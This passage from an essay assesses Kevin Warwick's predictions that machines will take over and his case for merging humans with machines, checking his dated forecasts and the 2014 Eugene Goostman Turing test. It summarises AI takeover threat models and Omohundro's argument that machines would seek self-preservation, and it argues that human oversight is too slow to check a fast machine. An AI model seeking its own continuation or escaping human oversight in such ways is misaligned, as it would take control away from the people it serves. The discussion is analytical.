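Merge Labs, which launched publicly in January 2026 with money from OpenAI, hopes to avoid putting electrodes in brain tissue by reaching neurons with molecules and ultrasound. Its co-founder Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, argued in his 2017 essay *The Merge* that merging with AI was probably the best outcome for humanity. Musk makes a similar case for Neuralink, arguing that speech and typing are too slow and that a faster link to computers would help people keep up with AI. If Merge Labs succeeds, healthy people may be able to try such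 a link at much lower risk, but the link would still have to improve an ability that matters for staying in control of machines.

### Would merger keep people in control?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted the case for implants. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he argued that they carry serious medical risks, and that healthy people can get most of the same benefits from devices outside the body. A faster connection to the brain would not help much, because the eye already sends it nearly ten million bits a second and the slow part is making sense of them. If an implant delivered a 100,000-word book in one second, a person who understands 250 words a minute would still need 400 minutes to take it in. Bostrom also noted that each brain stores concepts in its own pattern of connections, so a thought can't simply be copied from one person to another like a file.

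Andy Clark, another philosopher, argued in *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003) that people are already cyborgs, because human brains readily make tools such as notebooks and phones part of how they think. On this view, the skin is not an important boundary. A review titled *"I, cyborg" Kevin Warwick* added that external devices have a practical advantage, because the owner of a phone or calculator can replace it if it crashes. Warwick called Clark's view "somewhat flippant". He draws the line at the nervous system because he thinks a direct link to it changes a person's consciousness, while a tool outside the body leaves consciousness largely unchanged.

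That reply creates a problem for the merger argument. Warwick wanted people to link themselves to machines so that humans, with human concerns, would keep making the decisions. But he told Salon that a linked person is "something different" whose "values and judgment will change". If the change is large enough, the decisions will be made by beings who no longer care about what people care about now. Warwick's story of the cow suggests that he expects this.

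Susan Schneider, a philosopher who studies minds and machines, asked in *Artificial You* (2019) whether a person would survive merging with a machine. Many enthusiasts assume that a person is a pattern of information, which could continue in a machine. Schneider objects that a machine could run two copies of the pattern at once, and they can't both be the original person. This is a serious problem for anyone who plans to replace their brain bit by bit, but less so for the link that Warwick tried, which left his brain in place and used an array that a surgeon could remove.

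People may also link themselves to machines without really wanting to, and lose some control over their lives in exchange for a faster connection. In *Becoming Bionic* (2011), a report of one of his talks, Warwick compares the cyborg revolution to an elastic band stretched to breaking point and tells people that they will have to choose a side. In Horgan's *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, an interview about brain implants, a philosopher worries that people will feel pressured to use implants to stay competitive at work or college, and that companies could sell users' thoughts to the highest bidder.

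Even a willing and well-protected user would be too slow to judge everything the machine proposes. Suppose the machine half of a linked pair proposes 100 actions a second, and the human half needs two seconds to judge one. By the time the person has judged one action, the machine has proposed 200. If the machine waits for approval each time, the pair acts at one two-hundredth of the speed of a rival machine with no human partner. If it doesn't wait, 199 of every 200 actions go ahead without anyone judging them. Armies and trading firms would then have the same reason to remove the human that they had for automating in the first place.

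The delay can be worthwhile when there is time for it, because even a slow person has real control if they can understand a proposal and refuse it. People could also set the aims in advance and review only the most important choices. But a manager with a screen can do that without surgery, and it works only if the machine follows those aims when nobody is checking. In a closer merger, the computer would work as an extra part of the brain with no aims of its own. Its makers would also first have to know how to build a powerful machine that reliably serves a person's purposes, and if they knew that, people would have much less need to merge with it.

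## The forecasts checked, and the verdicts of critics and later writers

Warwick attached dates to his forecasts, so some can now be checked, but most of the dates survive only in other people's words. Connor summarized two from the September 1995 talk without quoting them. The publisher, Century, included three more in its 1997 blurb for *March of the Machines*. The last comes from a 2013 remark that an interviewer read back to Warwick six years later, in BBVA OpenMind's *In the future we will link our brains with artificial intelligence systems*.

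| Forecast | Whose wording | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer will match some human thinking abilities within 50 years | Connor, 1995 | 2045 | Right, and early |
| Machines that out-think people could begin to take over by the end of the next century | Connor, 1995 | 2100 | Has not happened; still open |
| Robots with the brain power of insects already exist | Publisher, 1997 | 1997 | No agreed measure |
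| Robots with the brain power of cats will exist within five years | Publisher, 1997 | 2002 | Wrong |
| Robots more intelligent than people will exist in ten to 50 years | Publisher, 1997 | 2007 to 2047 | Still open |
| A robot may have a brain the size of a human one in 10 to 15 years | BBVA OpenMind's interviewer, 2019 | 2023 to 2028 | Depends on what "size" means |

The first forecast was right, but it was easy to make. Warwick told the same meeting that machines could already beat some of the best chess players, so by his own account they matched people at one kind of thinking. In May 1997, two months after the book came out, Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a full match. Programs now write software, prove new theorems and hold conversations that people mistake for human ones.

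The cat forecast was badly wrong, as a rough calculation would have shown at the time. A honeybee has about a million nerve cells and a cat about a billion, a difference of about ten doublings. If computing power doubles every two years, that takes 20 years. In five years it grows less than sixfold. Reaching a person's roughly 86 billion nerve cells would take another 13 years, so if machines matched an insect in 1997, they would match a person in about 2030. Cell counts are a poor guide to intelligence, since somebody also has to work out what program to run. But by this measure, the publisher's range for human intelligence was much more reasonable than its five years for a cat.

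That range is the hardest entry to score. People often repeat the forecast with a shorter deadline of ten years or a couple of decades, and those versions have already failed, but the deadline in the publisher's wording is 2047. AI already outdoes nearly everyone at some demanding intellectual work, while still making simple mistakes that most people would not. The blurb was also about robots, and a program that proves theorems can't do physical work such as changing a nappy. Someone who takes the subjective view of intelligence in *QI* could call the forecast correct today, but it has not yet come true if it requires a robot that beats people at everything, including work with its hands.

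Warwick's 40-year range was wide, but his forecast was still bolder than most. Fifteen years later, Yampolskiy (2012) reported in *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* that many researchers and futurologists expected a machine to match people at every task in 20 to 200 years, or between 2032 and 2212.

Machines have not come to dominate humanity. Connor's wording, that machines "could begin" to take over, would be hard to refute even in 2100, and it might be hard to tell when a takeover had begun. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, describe a gradual route in which people hand more and more decisions to machines until replacing them becomes very difficult, even if the machines no longer serve their owners. They also give a small example of machines acting too fast for people to step in, the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, to which rapid automated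 trading contributed. Warwick had worried about computers that trade on the stock exchange, so the crash counts in his favour as a warning about speed, though it was not an attempt by machines to take control.

### The Eugene Goostman test

In June 2014 Warwick and colleagues from Reading ran a Turing test at the Royal Society in London with five programs and 30 judges. Each judge exchanged typed messages with two hidden partners at once, a person and a program, and after five minutes decided whether each was human. A program called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa in Ukraine, convinced ten of the judges, or 33%. Warwick announced that a machine had passed Alan Turing's test for the first time.

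The announcement relied on a pass mark of 30%, and critics doubted that Turing had set one. In 1950 he wrote that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) treats this as a forecast of how well programs would do by 2000. The 30% mark is also a strange standard for success, since a program can meet it without fooling most judges.

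Even if 30% was the right mark, the program only narrowly passed it. If one of the ten judges it convinced had decided differently, it would have scored exactly 30%, and the organisers required more than that. With only 30 judges, its true success rate could plausibly have been from about 19% to 51%. It had scored 29% at a similar event in 2012.

Critics also objected that the program posed as a 13-year-old boy writing in a second language. Such a boy has an excuse for not knowing things, changing the subject and using odd English, so judges may forgive answers that would give away a program posing as an adult. Turing's rules don't forbid this, but it makes the test much easier to pass.

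Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California San Diego, ran a more careful version in 2025. Their judges also had five minutes with a person and a program, but had to choose one as the human, so a program they couldn't tell from a person would score 50%. The language model GPT-4.5 scored 73% when the researchers told it to act as a shy young person who knew internet culture, and 36% without that instruction. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that mostly turns people's statements back into questions, scored 23%.

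The two sets of scores are not strictly comparable, because the judges and procedures differed, but Goostman's 33% looks closer to ELIZA's score than to that of the model people picked over a real human. Warwick was right that machines would pass the Turing test, but he announced it about a decade too early. He had made a similar mistake when he credited the chess program Deep Blue with losing on purpose. In both cases he saw more in a machine than the evidence supported, which is a good reason to be careful with his descriptions of what his own robots could do.

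### The quarrel of 2000

AI researchers criticized Warwick long before most of these dates arrived. When the AISB committee protested against his Christmas Lectures in December 2000, Colton called him a "computologer", someone who uses computer science to tell the future as an astrologer uses astronomy. He used the same word for the physicist Roger Penrose, who had argued that computers would never be intelligent. The committee said it did not want to silence either man, but it thought most AI researchers disagreed with both.

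The committee's policy was to make no predictions about the long-term future of AI, to discourage people like Warwick. This was sensible for scientists who had no good method of forecasting, but it left them with no rival forecast, and they cited no survey of what AI researchers believed. Colton wrote that Warwick had often said that in their 50s, children then growing up would be slaves of robots. A child who was 12 at the time of the lectures will turn 50 in 2038, so it was too early in 2000, and is still too early, to show that this was wrong.

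Much of the criticism was about Warwick's conduct. Some scientists called him a "buffoon", according to Times Higher Education, and the technology news site The Register nicknamed him "Captain Cyborg". In *Reg jealous of my success, claims Captain Cyborg*, published before the 2002 implant, the site accused him of exaggerating his results and giving newspapers whatever they wanted. One example was his claim in August 2000 that watching television can raise IQ, while classical music, orange juice and talking to friends lower it. The Register thought the study behind this claim was a farce that had provided useful publicity for *QI*.

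These complaints are a reason not to take Warwick's word for things, but they don't make his prediction false. The Register also got a forecast wrong. It was confident that sending a signal into Warwick's arm would produce only a sharp reflex, but in 2002 he learned to recognise the pulses he received.

Other critics questioned his credentials. The Register searched for his papers and found fewer than 50, though he claimed more than 300. The University of Reading later counted an even higher number, so the search probably missed many papers. Richard Reeve checked 20 of Warwick's recent papers and found two on AI, which supported Colton's complaint that Warwick was not a spokesman for the field.

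Expertise in AI seems to be little help in predicting when the field will advance, so it matters less in judging Warwick's forecast. Armstrong and colleagues found no visible difference between the timelines of experts and non-experts. In one of their cases, the researchers who planned the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, should have been far more reliable than the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who attacked the whole approach. But the researchers were badly wrong and Dreyfus was largely right. Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest this is because people learn to predict well when they soon find out whether they were right, and a forecast for several decades ahead may be forgotten before anyone can check it.

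Blay Whitby of the University of Sussex criticised both Warwick and his prediction. The Register quoted him comparing Warwick to people who once strapped on feathered wings and jumped off towers, which did not advance the science of flight. As Sotala and Yampolskiy report, Whitby also pointed out that the most intelligent people have not consistently held the most authority, and he argued in a 2000 paper with Oliver that intelligent machines would have no particular motive to act against people.

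The first point is a good reply to Warwick's premise that intelligence brings power, at least for differences between people. Those differences are small compared with the gap between people and cattle, which was the comparison Warwick had in mind. Sotala and Yampolskiy answer the second point with Omohundro's argument about self-preservation. They add that machines could be dangerous without being much cleverer than people, because they could copy themselves quickly and might coordinate better.

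Warwick's replies mostly avoided these points. He told The Guardian that putting himself out on a limb "probably makes a few people jealous", and that most of the media reported his work fairly. He suggested to Times Higher Education that it was arrogant to think humans would always be more intelligent than machines. That would have been a fair answer to Penrose, but not to the AISB committee, which had criticised Penrose as well.

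### What later writers made of the prediction

Warwick has a small place in the later literature on AI risk. Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, which has more than 300 references, lists the paperback of his book among works arguing that AI could cause a global catastrophe. It also cites the book for the claims that machines will do most jobs better than people and that it will pay to automate nearly all of them. But the survey explains why machines would harm anyone by citing Omohundro, Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who argued that a machine could destroy people through indifference.

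Warwick's remedy, merging with machines, attracted more interest. Sotala and Yampolskiy count it among the most promising proposals for the medium term and cite him as a supporter. They also note his doubts about uploading, the idea of copying a human mind into a computer, and cite his 2003 paper on the values that cyborgs might adopt. But they report a serious objection from de Garis that a computer could become so much more powerful than a brain that the human part would hardly count. Even Kurzweil, who favours direct links between brains and computers, expected them to help people keep up with machines for only a couple of extra decades.

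Yampolskiy's earlier paper cites Warwick only on merging humans with machines. Yampolskiy judged that becoming cyborgs was feasible and likely to work, but warned of a Pyrrhic victory in which people lose their humanity while defending it. He cited the novelist Samuel Butler for the prediction that machines would rule. Butler wrote in 1863, well over a century before Warwick took up the idea, that no truly philosophic person could doubt it.

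Armstrong and colleagues did not include Warwick's prediction among the five famous ones they examined, but their verdict on Omohundro would also fit Warwick. They found Omohundro's claims much better as a warning of what AI could do than as a statement of what it must do. Warwick's 1995 talk was a warning of this kind, and he told his audience that people would be left behind unless they found ways of "clipping extra power on to our brains". By 1997 he was claiming certainty, but his evidence had not improved nearly enough to justify it.

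Mark Bishop, who had worked under Warwick at Reading, rejected the forecast when it appeared and again in 2014. In *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, written in reply to a similar warning from the physicist Stephen Hawking, he argued that computers lack understanding, consciousness and mathematical insight. The first two objections don't answer Warwick's argument, because he never thought machines had to think or feel as people do to rule them, and a missile system can kill people without understanding anything. The third is a claim about what machines can do, but it is less convincing now that programs find proofs that had escaped mathematicians. Bishop's argument about weapons is stronger. He feared that badly designed autonomous systems could, because of their stupidity, set each other off and escalate a conflict to disaster, and this danger doesn't depend on any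 forecast of superhuman intelligence.

Scholars of religion and literature have been more interested in the story Warwick told than in whether it was true. Robert Geraci uses the name "Apocalyptic AI" for the belief, modelled on Jewish and Christian prophecy, that people will escape their weak bodies by moving their minds into machines. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, credit Moravec and Kurzweil with giving the movement its direction, and put Warwick in a footnote with other popular science authors. Warwick doesn't fit the pattern very well, because he predicted labour camps rather than paradise and wanted to add to the human body.

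Otto thought that Warwick's hopes and fears fed each other, because casting machines as an evil empire and ordinary people as helpless made the cyborg a superhero. He didn't dismiss the medical value of the implants, but he objected that Warwick's dreams influenced what counted as a successful experiment, and that Warwick seemed not to notice. In the test with his wife, Irena, for example, Warwick felt a thrilling new form of contact while she was in pain. Otto also retells a story from *I, Cyborg* about a Moscow psychiatric hospital where, soon after the 2002 operation, eleven patients claimed to have had implants like Warwick's. Warwick heard the story third-hand, from a journalist who had met a doctor at a party. Otto took the patients' claims as a way of saying that they had no control over their own lives, whereas Warwick was pleased to have had an effect so far away.

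### Warwick's later warnings

Warwick has kept to his main claim. DataEthics' *Will Artificial Intelligence Overtake Humans?*, a summary of a Guardian podcast from his years at Coventry, says he believes that computers will take over and that a post-human era will follow. He pointed to military drones and to a financial system that no longer depends on human experts, much the same examples he had used in 1997. Archives of IT's *Interview with Professor Kevin Warwick* reports that in June 2019 he also expected AI to make most existing jobs redundant while creating many new ones.

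By 2019, Warwick was more careful about dates. When BBVA OpenMind asked him that year about the robot with a human-sized brain, he said that nobody had built one yet, and talked about commercial progress in AI instead of renewing the forecast. Where he had once been certain that AI would reach the human level, he now argued that if it did, it would "shoot ahead" and be far better within a few years, because human intelligence improves slowly.

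Chess gives this some support. Deep Blue won its 1997 match by a single point, and in 2005 the chess computer Hydra scored five and a half points out of six against Michael Adams, one of the world's best players. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, and programs may improve more slowly at work where results are harder to judge.

Warwick told BBVA OpenMind that he would love to see himself as a techno-optimist. But he said that if machines more intelligent than people were in charge, "we may not even be around".
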